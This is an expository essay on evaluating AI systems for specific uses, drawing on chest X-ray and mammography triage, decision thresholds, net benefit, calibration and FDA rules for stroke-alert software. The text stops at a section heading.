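# Scoring AI outputs by the decisions they feed

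## What it means to evaluate an output for a use

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to learn how well it works and what harm it could do. Safety evaluations test for dangerous behaviour, and alignment evaluations test whether a system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. Most of them score the system as a whole. But people act on the system's outputs, and two people can act on the same output in very different ways. One response is to evaluate a system for a stated use, so that it passes or fails for a particular job.

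Suppose a program flags chest X-rays as abnormal. At one hospital, a radiologist reads every film, starting with the flagged ones. At another, patients whose films aren't flagged go home, and no radiologist looks at those films. If the program misses a collapsed lung, doctors at the first hospital find it some hours late, while those at the second may never find it. The program and its error rate are the same in both places. Should it pass an evaluation for ordering the reading list and fail one for sending patients home?

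Radiologists are considering both uses. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* describes a study in which a commercial tool, working outside its approved use, ruled out disease with no more critical misses than radiologists made. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports that one speaker at the society's 2025 meeting wanted "zero hallucination", consistency across all findings and a clear legal framework before software reads films alone. Another speaker pointed out that no pathologist re-verifies an automated white blood cell count.

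### The vocabulary

The *downstream decision* is the choice or action that an output informs or settles. *Triage* means using an output to decide which cases get attention, and how soon, while someone else still decides each case. A *final decision* is a decision that people act on without a further independent check. An *independent check* is a later step that can reject the output using evidence the output did not influence.

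That last condition is easy to miss in practice. In German breast-cancer screening, software tags some mammograms as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that where radiologists worked with the AI, it tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. The radiologists still sent 8,032 of these for further discussion, and 20 turned out to be cancer. If the tag had been the final decision, those 20 women would have been told their results were clear. In the comparison group, radiologists reading without the AI's help found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged normal, or about 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The numbers are small, and radiologists' reading habits had put more normal examinations into the AI group, so the gap may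 mean little. It is also what one would expect if a "normal" tag makes radiologists look less carefully, in which case they are only partly an independent check.

*Intended use* means the purpose, users and setting for which a maker offers a system. In US device law, it depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), advertising or the circumstances of distribution can be evidence of that intent. The EU's AI Act uses the term "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines to include the specific context and conditions of use that the provider gives in instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

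A *context of use* is narrower than an intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines it as the specific role and scope of a model in answering one question. The FDA wants the description to include any other evidence people will use with the output. For example, "prioritising chest films" could be an intended use, while "ordering the overnight list at this hospital, with a radiologist reading every film by morning" is closer to a context of use.

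*Fitness for purpose* means being good enough for a stated use, rather than good in general. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary for drug and device developers, describes it as a conclusion that a measure has been validated sufficiently for its proposed use. It distinguishes "analytical validation", which establishes that an instrument performs acceptably on technical measures such as precision, from any finding that the instrument is useful.

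### What the accuracy figures count

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial X-ray program on 63,083 adult films from five UK NHS hospital sites over a year. They compared its output with the radiologists' reports. The trial was silent, meaning the program ran alongside ordinary care without affecting it. The inner counts below are approximate, worked back from the published totals and percentages.

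| | Report: abnormal | Report: normal | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28,900 | 21,760 | 50,660 |
| Unflagged | 750 | 11,670 | 12,420 |
| All films | 29,650 | 33,430 | 63,080 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags (28,900 of the 29,650 abnormal films, or 97%). *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (11,670 of 33,430, or 35%). Computing either requires knowing which patients are ill. The predictive values start from what a doctor at work knows, which is only whether there is a flag. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are real (57% here), and the *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged cases that are truly clear (94%).

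For a hospital that wants to send patients home, almost all the relevant results are in the row of unflagged films. The radiologist had reported something abnormal in about 6% of them. Many of these disagreements were harmless or spurious. Reviewers set aside 412 that came from errors by the language software that had labelled the reports, and found 31 misses that mattered clinically. Storey and colleagues put the rate of significant misses at 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all the films. But only the 12,422 patients with unflagged films were candidates for going home, and among them the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

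The reading list has a different weakness, which is that the program flagged 80% of all films. A radiologist who starts with the flagged films has most of the day's work in front of her, and more than two-fifths of those films are normal. The program can help her by setting aside the remaining films, roughly a fifth of the total, to be read later. A miss among those causes a delay. Whether one serious miss in 400 is too many when the program is used to send patients home depends on how bad each kind of error is, which an accuracy table doesn't show.

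Predictive values also move with how common the disease is. In the British data almost half the films were abnormal. In preventive screening the reported share runs from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that sorts such films. Take 10,000 screening films of which 500 are abnormal, and keep the program's sensitivity and specificity as they were. It now flags 485 abnormal films and 6,175 normal ones. The positive predictive value falls from 57% to about 7%, while the negative predictive value rises above 99%. (In a real clinic the sensitivity would probably change too, since screening turns up milder disease.)

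### Decision, person and setting

People who want evaluation "in context" may mean different things by it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) starts from the place where an organisation will use a system. Its worked example is a public rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for the job of controller. The software is intended only to rank applicants before interviews, so its output feeds the decision about whom to interview. Recruitment is busy and time-pressured, and it fills safety-critical posts across 20 regions. Applicants are affected by the tool but never see it, and a ranking that is harmless for most of them could be unfair to one whose career does not fit the usual pattern.

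These can vary separately. If the company starts rejecting everyone below rank 50 without reading their applications, the operator and the applicant stay the same and only the decision changes, yet the evidence that was enough for an aid to human screeners may no longer be enough. The ranking matters much less if the tool is used for the original decision at a firm with five applicants a year and plenty of time to read their applications. An evaluation can take account of one of these and ignore the others, so a buyer learns little from "we tested it in context" until the tester explains which ones the test covered.

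The word "purpose" is similarly ambiguous. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a template for documenting AI evaluations, lists four purposes: developing a model, selecting one, deploying one and doing research. Those are reasons for running a test. Someone can run a test for deployment without specifying which decisions the model's outputs will feed.

### Two kinds of drift

Systems and the work around them change after an evaluation. In the FDA's draft guidance, *data drift* means that new inputs differ from the data developers used to train the model, which may change its performance. For example, a hospital buys a new X-ray machine or begins to serve an older population, and the program makes more mistakes. *Drift from approved use* is a change in how people use the output. The machine and the patients stay the same, but the night staff, short of radiologists, begin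 to discharge people whose X-rays the program hasn't flagged.

Monitoring accuracy has a fair chance of catching data drift, but it can miss a change of role entirely, because every accuracy figure may stay the same. The maker's legal position may not change either. Under the US rule, a product's intended uses can change after it reaches the market, but merely knowing that clinicians use an approved device in an unapproved way does not count as intending that use. The AI Act comes closer to covering a change of role with its category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour the provider could have predicted.

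Changing a program's role is not an error if someone evaluates it in the new role. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* shows how this can be done. The researchers took a program that was built to find disease and scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100. Using the same program to rule disease out required a new score and a new cut-off. They defined a film's "normality" as 100 minus its highest abnormality score, then tested the maker's default cut-off, which was designed for finding abnormalities, and a conservative one with a specificity of 95%. Because the target was now a normal film, that specificity meant that only 5% of abnormal films would be classed as normal.

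### Older versions of the idea

Educational testers debated this question long before language models existed. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick wrote that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, and is "not a property of the test". One of his examples is a test of subject knowledge with questions that are hard to read. As a measure of knowledge, it is unfair to poor readers, whose scores come out too low. But if an employer wants to predict performance in a job that requires both the knowledge and the reading, the same difficulty is relevant and the same scores may be valid. The main American professional standards for testing likewise define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test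 validity*).

Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned this into a procedure. The tester writes out each inference that leads from a person's responses to an interpretation of the score and then to its use, and checks the evidence for each. More ambitious claims need more support. For the X-ray program, the chain might run from "no flag" to "nothing on this film needs treatment" to "this patient can go home". Kane insists that validating an interpretation does not validate a use that rests on it. For example, the film may be clear while the patient has a clot that does not show on it. Rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation, either. A hospital that stops discharging patients based on the flag can keep using it to order the list.

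The philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) gives a parallel account for scientific models, such as those that forecast storms. In *Model Evaluation*, she calls a model adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people are very likely to achieve the purpose in uses of that type. Adequacy therefore depends jointly on the target that the model represents, the user, the method of use, the background circumstances and the goal. A set of equations can be very accurate and still fail to explain anything to users who find it too complex. A forecasting model that fails because it amplifies errors in the initial data can succeed at the same goal once someone estimates those data differently. On this view, it is a mistake to credit a model in general for past successes, since they may have little bearing on the next task.

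Parker also separates direct tests of adequacy, on a sample of the very uses in question, from indirect tests on something similar. Scientists don't want to wait for a reactor leak to test a model of the fallout, so they test it on other materials in other places and accept weaker support. The British X-ray trial was an indirect test of both hospital uses, since no patient went home because of the program and no radiologist read a film differently after seeing its output.

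### The opposing view

On the opposing view, a safety score should describe the model regardless of how anyone uses it. Some testing theorists hold the equivalent position about exams. They argue that what a score means and whether to act on it are separate questions, and that using "validity" to cover both confuses them. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that fitness for purpose can be a poor standard when the people who produce data are separate from those who use them. The separation is even greater for an AI developer with millions of customers, and a score tied to one use would give most of them little information. A developer could also pick an easy use, pass, and leave customers to find the harder ones. Parker concedes part of this, since on her account an evaluator may measure general accuracy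 first and work out later which purposes it serves. Defenders of the general score would stop at the measurement and leave the choice of use, and responsibility for it, to whoever makes the decision.

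## Why the pass mark depends on the cost of error

Philosophers of science debated in the 1950s whether anyone can stop at the measurement in this way. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that no scientist can, because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. One would want far more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

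If Rudner is right, someone who passes a program that reads X-rays has judged, perhaps without noticing, how bad it is to miss a collapsed lung. Rudner considered the objection that scientists could just report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether that is probable enough. He answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires the same kind of judgement.

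Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the view Rudner had dismissed. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The probability that the whole batch is safe might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor inoculating children, and the hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify which use is intended. If the laboratory accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, it will give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because that standard is wrong for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the laboratory can either give both people the same probability and let each of them decide, or make a separate decision about acceptability for each use.

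Someone evaluating an AI system can report something like the general score that opponents of use-based evaluation want, or can evaluate the system for a particular use. Jeffrey's argument counts against a third option, which is issuing a single pass that covers every use.

Jeffrey admitted that his own view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probability of a hypothesis, and it doesn't look much like science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without adding a degree of confirmation. He answered Rudner's point about accepting probabilities by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. This reply seems too quick, because anyone who prints "94%" in a report has at some point stopped checking the figure and accepted it.

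Heather Douglas later sided with Rudner in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that the consequences of error matter before scientists state a probability, because they must first choose methods and classify unclear evidence. She allows them to ask for more evidence when a mistake would be worse, but not to believe that an outcome won't happen because it would be bad. The reviewers in the British X-ray trial faced this kind of choice when they decided that 31 of the program's misses mattered clinically. Stricter reviewers would have reported a higher rate of serious misses from the same films.

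Katie Steele reached a similar conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, partly by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results. An evaluator who must grade a system as low, medium or high risk has to choose a grade for borderline results, and rating the risk too low rarely does the same harm as rating it too high. An evaluator persuaded by Douglas and Steele can still publish error rates and leave the decision to the user, but should also publish how they graded the borderline results.

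### The decision threshold

Jeffrey's doctor and vet each need a rule for turning a probability into an action. Let p be the probability that a case is real. Acting on a case that isn't real costs C_FP, the cost of a false positive or false alarm. Failing to act on a real case costs C_FN, the cost of a false negative or miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. Acting is better when

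(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, t. It is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, and 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Because t depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, nobody has to put a price on a life or a wrongful arrest, but they do have to judge how much worse one error is than the other.

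Doctors can find their ratio by asking how many procedures they would do, at most, to find one case of a disease. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy.

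The threshold can also change while the forecasting model stays the same. In another of their examples, a drug cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a side effect as harmful as a heart attack in 1% of those who take it. The drug is worth taking if the patient's risk is above 10%. If a better drug with the same side effect rate cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. A patient with a forecast risk of 7% would therefore benefit on balance from the second drug but not the first.

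### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold into a score for tests and prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For n cases with TP correct flags and FP false ones, the *net benefit* is

TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN, so it converts false alarms into the same units as real cases found. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven real cases in every hundred people with no false alarms. Vickers and colleagues compare each tool with two alternatives that don't need it, acting on everyone and acting on no one, the second of which always has a net benefit of zero.

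Suppose a bank has 1,000 suspicious accounts, and fraudsters are using 100 of them. It buys software with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. The software flags 95 of the fraudulent accounts and misses 5. It also flags 135 of the 900 legitimate ones.

At first the bank uses the flags for triage. A flag sends the account to an analyst, and a missed fraud costs the bank as much as twenty investigations. Catching the fraud takes one investigation, so a miss leaves the bank worse off by the cost of nineteen, and t is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. Later the bank decides to close every flagged account automatically. It considers closing an honest customer's account four times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one open, so t is now 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80.

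| Policy | Net benefit when a flag means "investigate" (t = 0.05) | Net benefit when a flag means "close" (t = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on flagged accounts | 0.088 | −0.445 |
| Act on every account | 0.053 | −3.5 |
| Act on no account | 0 | 0 |

The software passes for triage, where it beats both alternatives, but fails for closing accounts, where it does worse than never closing any. The 135 false flags do little harm when each one wastes an analyst's time, but a great deal when each one locks an innocent person out of their money.

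Following the software is better than doing nothing when t is below its positive predictive value, here 95/230 or 41%, and better than acting on everyone when t is above the share of unflagged cases that are real, here 5/770 or about 0.65%. A tool's predictive values therefore set the range of t in which it is useful, though both limits change with the proportion of real cases.

### A reviewer who checks the flags

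Now suppose an analyst investigates each flagged account before the bank closes it. She keeps every correct flag and rejects 90% of the false ones. The bank wrongly closes about 14 accounts instead of 135, and the net benefit at t = 0.80 rises from −0.445 to 0.041, so the same software now passes.

When the work piles up, the analyst accepts four flags in five without reading them and checks the rest as carefully as before. She accepts 108 of the 135 false flags unread and misses about three more when checking, so the bank wrongly closes about 111 accounts. The net benefit drops to −0.348. At this threshold, the 95 correct closures outweigh at most 23 wrongful ones, so she could accept only about one flag in twelve unread before the arrangement became worse than closing no accounts.

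If a bank tells an evaluator only that "a human reviews every flag", the evaluator still needs to know what share of false flags the reviewer rejects in ordinary work, because that share decides the result. The example also assumes, generously, that the analyst never rejects a correct flag. She can't recover the five frauds the software missed, because those accounts never reach her. If she looks only at the transactions the software has highlighted, she isn't an independent check, and her rejection rate may be much lower on the errors that matter.

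### What general scores assume about use

People who want a score that doesn't depend on the use often report accuracy, the share of cases a tool gets right. The bank's software has an accuracy of 86%, but a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 accounts are legitimate. That ranking is wrong for triage, because accuracy gives a missed fraud and a false alarm equal weight, which is right only when the threshold is 0.5.

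Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. At the third, a health conference, the most common measure was AUC, the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. AUC also implies a set of costs. Flores and colleagues, building on earlier work by the statistician David Hand, explain that it averages losses over thresholds in proportion to how often the model produces each score. When an evaluator compares two models by AUC, the relative cost assigned to a miss therefore depends on which model is being tested, rather than being set by people such as patients or judges.

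The *Brier score* looks more neutral. For a forecast p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the case is real and 0 if it isn't, the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. Suppose the bank's software gives a fraudulent account a probability of 0.3. Users with thresholds below 0.3 will act on it, correctly. Those with higher thresholds will miss it. Charge each miss 1 − t and each false alarm t, which keeps the two costs in the ratio that the threshold implies. Adding up the misses for all thresholds from 0.3 to 1 gives

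∫ (1 − t) dt = (1 − 0.3)²/2 = 0.245,

exactly half the Brier score of 0.49. For an honest account the losses are false alarms, for users with thresholds between 0 and p, and they add up to p²/2. In both cases the Brier score is twice the cost-weighted loss, integrated over every threshold from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues trace the formula to work from 1966 and credit Schervish (1989) with seeing that it is an average over decisions. (Their own statement of the theorem omits the factor of two, which affects no rankings.)

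An evaluator who reports a Brier score assumes that all decision thresholds matter equally, so half the weight falls on uses where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Every other scoring rule also makes an assumption about how much each threshold matters. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) sets out a result that pairs every bounded proper scoring rule with a decision problem, and every bounded decision problem with a proper scoring rule.

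Flores and colleagues suggest averaging over only the thresholds that someone might reasonably hold. Their example is tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. Experts disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, with thresholds ranging from 1.66% to 3%. That interval gets just over 1% of the weight in an ordinary Brier score. The researchers compared four models, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best score over the disputed interval, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital choosing by the ordinary score would therefore have rejected the model that was best for this decision.

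This proposal partly answered medical statisticians who had argued in 2017 that doctors shouldn't use the Brier score to judge clinical value, because it counts thresholds that no clinician would consider. At any one threshold, net benefit and the cost-weighted loss rank tools identically, but the two sides disagree about which thresholds to average. Averaging requires assuming that the cost of a miss stays fixed while the cost of a false alarm varies. That assumption suits patients who agree about the value of survival but disagree about the side effects of treatment. It fits less well where people also disagree about how bad a miss is.

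### When one tool is better for every decision

There are cases in which a buyer can ignore the use. The statistician David Blackwell worked out which ones in the early 1950s. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out his theorem, three statements about two information sources, A and B, are equivalent:

- Someone could produce B's outputs by adding random noise to A's, without knowing anything more about the cases.
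- Any decision strategy that is possible with B is also possible with A.
- Everyone who makes the best use of their information does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever their costs.

If the bank's software had a cheaper version that randomly switched off a tenth of the flags, no customer should prefer that version, whatever their threshold. But with most pairs of tools, neither is better for every customer. Suppose a rival program has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, so that it flags 70 of the frauds and only 9 honest accounts. For triage, at t = 0.05, its net benefit is 0.070, compared with 0.088 for the original software. For closing accounts, at t = 0.80, the rival scores 0.034 and the original −0.445. The ranking reverses at a threshold of about 0.17. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) states that without Blackwell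 dominance "there is no context-free ranking". A general evaluation can therefore still report both error rates for each program, but it can't rank these programs for all uses.

Even where one source dominates, the guarantee covers only people who adjust their actions to the new information. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proves that people who follow a fixed rule can do worse with better data. Suppose the bank investigates any account with at least an 8% chance of fraud, although its costs imply a threshold of 5%. With no software, every account has a 10% chance, so the analysts investigate them all. New software then sorts the accounts into two equal groups, with fraud chances of 6% and 14%. Both are above 5%, so the bank should still investigate every account. Under its 8% rule, however, it skips the first group, misses 30 frauds per 1,000 accounts, and sees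 its net benefit fall from 0.053 to 0.047. A buyer who upgrades to a more informative model without changing the cut-offs can't assume that the old pass still holds.

### Calibration for the decisions people face

Jeffrey's first option was to hand over a probability, which works only if users can trust it. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the cases given a probability of 30%, about 30% turn out to be real, and likewise for every other probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives every user, however bad each kind of error is for them. Users can calculate their average loss in advance by treating the forecasts as true ("no surprises"). If they also act as if the forecasts were true, no other way of acting on the same forecasts would have done better on average ("no regrets").

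This is the best support in decision theory for a general evaluation, because one set of calibrated probabilities can serve both the analyst and the person who closes accounts. But a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows this with two calibrated predictors, only one of which is useful. A program that gave all 1,000 accounts a 10% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the bank distinguish fraudulent accounts from legitimate ones.

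Real forecasters are also only roughly calibrated, and the natural measure of their miscalibration is the *calibration decision loss*. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes it as the most that any user, facing any decision with bounded stakes, could lose by acting on the forecasts without correcting them. Gopalan and colleagues explain that no finite set of test cases is enough to estimate this loss when every correction is allowed. It can be estimated if the auditor considers only simple corrections, such as those that keep the forecasts in the same order.

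With more than two outcomes, full calibration is much harder to check because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement called *decision calibration*. The loss that a user calculates from the forecasts must match, on average, the loss the user actually suffers, but only for a stated set of loss functions and decision rules. If users choose among a small number of actions, the amount of data needed stays manageable. The company that makes the model would advertise the set of decisions it has checked, much like a statement of intended use, and a hospital could look up whether its own decision is included.

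Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on a public collection of skin images with seven possible diagnoses, for a hospital choosing whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's true losses were generally much greater than it would have expected from the forecasts. Afterwards the two nearly matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the hospital mostly gained a better estimate of the losses its errors would cause. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds on average over patients, not for each patient. It also covers only decisions based on the forecast alone. This excludes decisions by a dermatologist who weighs the forecast against the patient's history, which is a real restriction if the forecasts are meant to help dermatologists.

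### A zone where humans must decide

So far the software has either settled a case or passed it on, under one rule for all cases. The bank could also divide the cases by score. Suppose the analyst's investigations are always right and each costs one unit. A missed fraud costs 20 units, as before, and closing an honest account costs 80. If p is the probability of fraud, leaving an account alone has an expected cost of 20p, which is cheaper than investigating when p is below 5%. Closing it without investigating has an expected cost of 80 × (1 − p), which is cheaper only when p is above 98.75%. The analyst should investigate the cases between those two figures.

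SA-ROC (Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic), from *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), builds a similar division into an evaluation. Clinicians set a minimum positive predictive value for ruling disease in and a minimum negative predictive value for ruling it out. A set of past cases is then used to find the two cut-off scores that meet those targets. Software may act alone on scores above the upper cut-off or below the lower one. A human must review cases with scores in between, the "Gray Zone", and the size of this zone shows how much work the software will leave for hospital staff.

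Researchers tested two FDA-cleared cancer-detection programs on 1,000 mammograms. The first program had the better AUC (0.928 against 0.882) and left less work for humans at moderate safety targets. But when the researchers required that the software clear no woman who had cancer, the second program could clear 290 women and the first only 167.

The reversal illustrates how the winner depends on the choice of standard, but it is not a sound basis for sending 290 women in every thousand home. At the strictest setting, the method puts the lower cut-off just below the lowest-scoring cancer in the sample, so it cannot miss a cancer in that sample. One cancer with an unusually low score in the next thousand films would move the cut-off. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest cut-offs depend on a few extreme scores and may be unstable.

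A second problem affects the more moderate targets. A predictive value is an average over a whole zone, but the decision threshold applies to each case. Suppose a hundred films each have a 99% chance of cancer and ten each have a 55% chance, for an average of 95%. Together they would meet a 95% target, so the software would act alone on all 110, including the ten at 55%. A hospital could fix this by setting the target for the cases nearest the cut-off, if it had enough of them to measure.

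The method also lets a hospital enter the cost of each type of error and work out the best policy. When the researchers entered costs for a hospital that finds any missed cancer unacceptable, the best policy was for the software to clear nobody. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a related approach for medical models, which uses a model's answer only where its errors stay within an explicit budget.

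### Disputed costs and free text

This assumes that someone can say how much each error matters. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* maintains that in most applications the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply, persuasively, that nobody can use a model without a threshold. A patient's 40% risk can't help anyone decide about a biopsy if no one can tell whether 40% is high or low. People who act on a model's outputs have a threshold, even if they have never written it down.

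An evaluator often doesn't need to know the exact threshold. Vickers and colleagues plot net benefit over a range of thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might hold, and recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the range. For prostate biopsy they stop at 20%, because they think nobody should demand a higher risk of serious cancer before agreeing to the procedure. The bank's software is worth following at any threshold between 0.65% and 41%, so the result is the same whether managers set the threshold for an investigation at 2% or 10%. Regulators sometimes make a rougher version of the same judgement. In its draft guidance, the FDA grades a model's risk by its influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong one.

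Harder disputes are about whose costs to count. Suppose the bank's managers want a threshold of 0.30 for closing an account and its customers want 0.80. The software passes at the managers' threshold, with a net benefit of 0.037, and fails badly at the customers'. Calculation can't settle which group should choose, but the evaluator can at least publish both results so that the managers can't present their own threshold as a technical finding.

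Free text, such as a paragraph of advice, doesn't come with a probability to compare with a threshold. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the answers are unreliable and change with the wording of the question, and training on human feedback makes calibration worse. Researchers can read a probability off the model if they reduce its answer to a label. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), for example, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the single word "yes" or "no".

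Models designed to choose among fixed options can be fairly well calibrated. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points for its three main models on 7,800 test questions, while three competing systems were off by 8.9 to 19.3 points and were consistently overconfident. Whether an error of 2.4 points is acceptable depends on the use. It would hardly matter to someone with a threshold of 50%, but it is larger than the entire range over which experts disagree about tamoxifen.

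Longer answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which parts to check. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into separate claims and gives each its own probability, based partly on whether the model repeats the claim when asked again. The method reduced calibration error on factual questions, but it failed on some questions with a false premise, where a reader most needs a warning. Scores attached to claims also can't cover what an answer leaves out, such as when to call an ambulance for a headache.

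Net benefit can be calculated without probabilities, however. The bank's software produced only flags, and the calculation required only a threshold and the number of right and wrong actions that followed. An evaluator could do the same for a chatbot by counting how many people seek urgent care after reading its answers when they need it, and how many do so when they don't. This is slower and more expensive than marking the text, and the result may not hold for people outside the study, who might act differently on the same words.

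## Stroke software cleared for triage and used for diagnosis

Stroke care is one of the few fields in which researchers have studied what doctors do after an AI alert as well as how often the alert is right. In many severe strokes, a clot blocks a large artery supplying the brain (a large vessel occlusion). A specialist can often pull the clot out with a catheter in a procedure called *thrombectomy*. Brain tissue dies while the patient waits, so hospitals try to save minutes at every step. Software can help read the CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries after an injection of dye.

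The hospital's system sends a copy of the scan to a program, which estimates whether a large artery is blocked. If the result passes a preset threshold, the program sends an alert and a compressed preview to the stroke team's phones. The original scan stays in the queue, and a radiologist reads it whether or not there was an alert. In February 2018, the FDA authorised the first product of this kind in the US, ContaCT from Viz.ai. According to the device database Innolitics, clinicians who get an alert are responsible for viewing the full-quality images before making decisions about care, and shouldn't rely on the program "to make or confirm diagnosis".

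### What each class of software has to prove

ContaCT was the first device in a new FDA class, radiological triage and notification software, which the agency later wrote into the federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080 (FDA, 2020). Neighbouring rules cover software that does more than triage and notify. The table summarises them from the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations.

| Class | What the software may do | What the maker must show |
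|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (892.2080) | Alert clinicians to an urgent scan, without pointing to a place on it or removing any scan from the queue | "Effective triage", such as faster review of urgent scans, plus the software's own accuracy |
| Detection (892.2070) | Point the reader to parts of an image that may be abnormal, but not triage or recommend a diagnosis | Readers perform better with it |
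| Diagnosis of suspected cancer (892.2060) | Describe features of a lesion that a reader has to judge | Readers perform better with it, plus the software's own accuracy |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Find, locate and characterise fractures, lesions and other findings | Readers with the same training and experience as the intended users are more accurate with it, plus the software's own accuracy |

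The requirements differ because the two kinds of software affect the reader differently. A triage program runs alongside "the standard of care, which remains the default option for all cases". If it misses a blockage, the radiologist should still find it when she reaches that scan in the queue. A detection program changes where she looks, so its maker has to test it on people. Under the FDA's *Product Classification* entry for triage software, the program may give no information from its analysis beyond the alert.

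In practice, makers of triage software have needed much less evidence. Yuba and Iwasaki (2022), in *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices*, examined 45 AI imaging products on the US market. Every triage program had reached the market on "standalone" tests, in which the maker runs the software on stored scans with no doctor involved. Detection and diagnosis products had needed studies of doctors reading scans, apart from some updates to existing products. ContaCT's test used 300 angiograms and gave a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. A test like this can measure how quickly the software sends an alert, but not whether anyone acts on it sooner.

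Not every regulator divides the evidence this way. Yuba and Iwasaki found no clear link between the type of software and the type of test in Japan. For software that finds polyps during a colonoscopy, the US maker ran a randomised trial with 685 patients, while Japanese makers won approval with standalone tests.

### The same alerts, judged for two decisions

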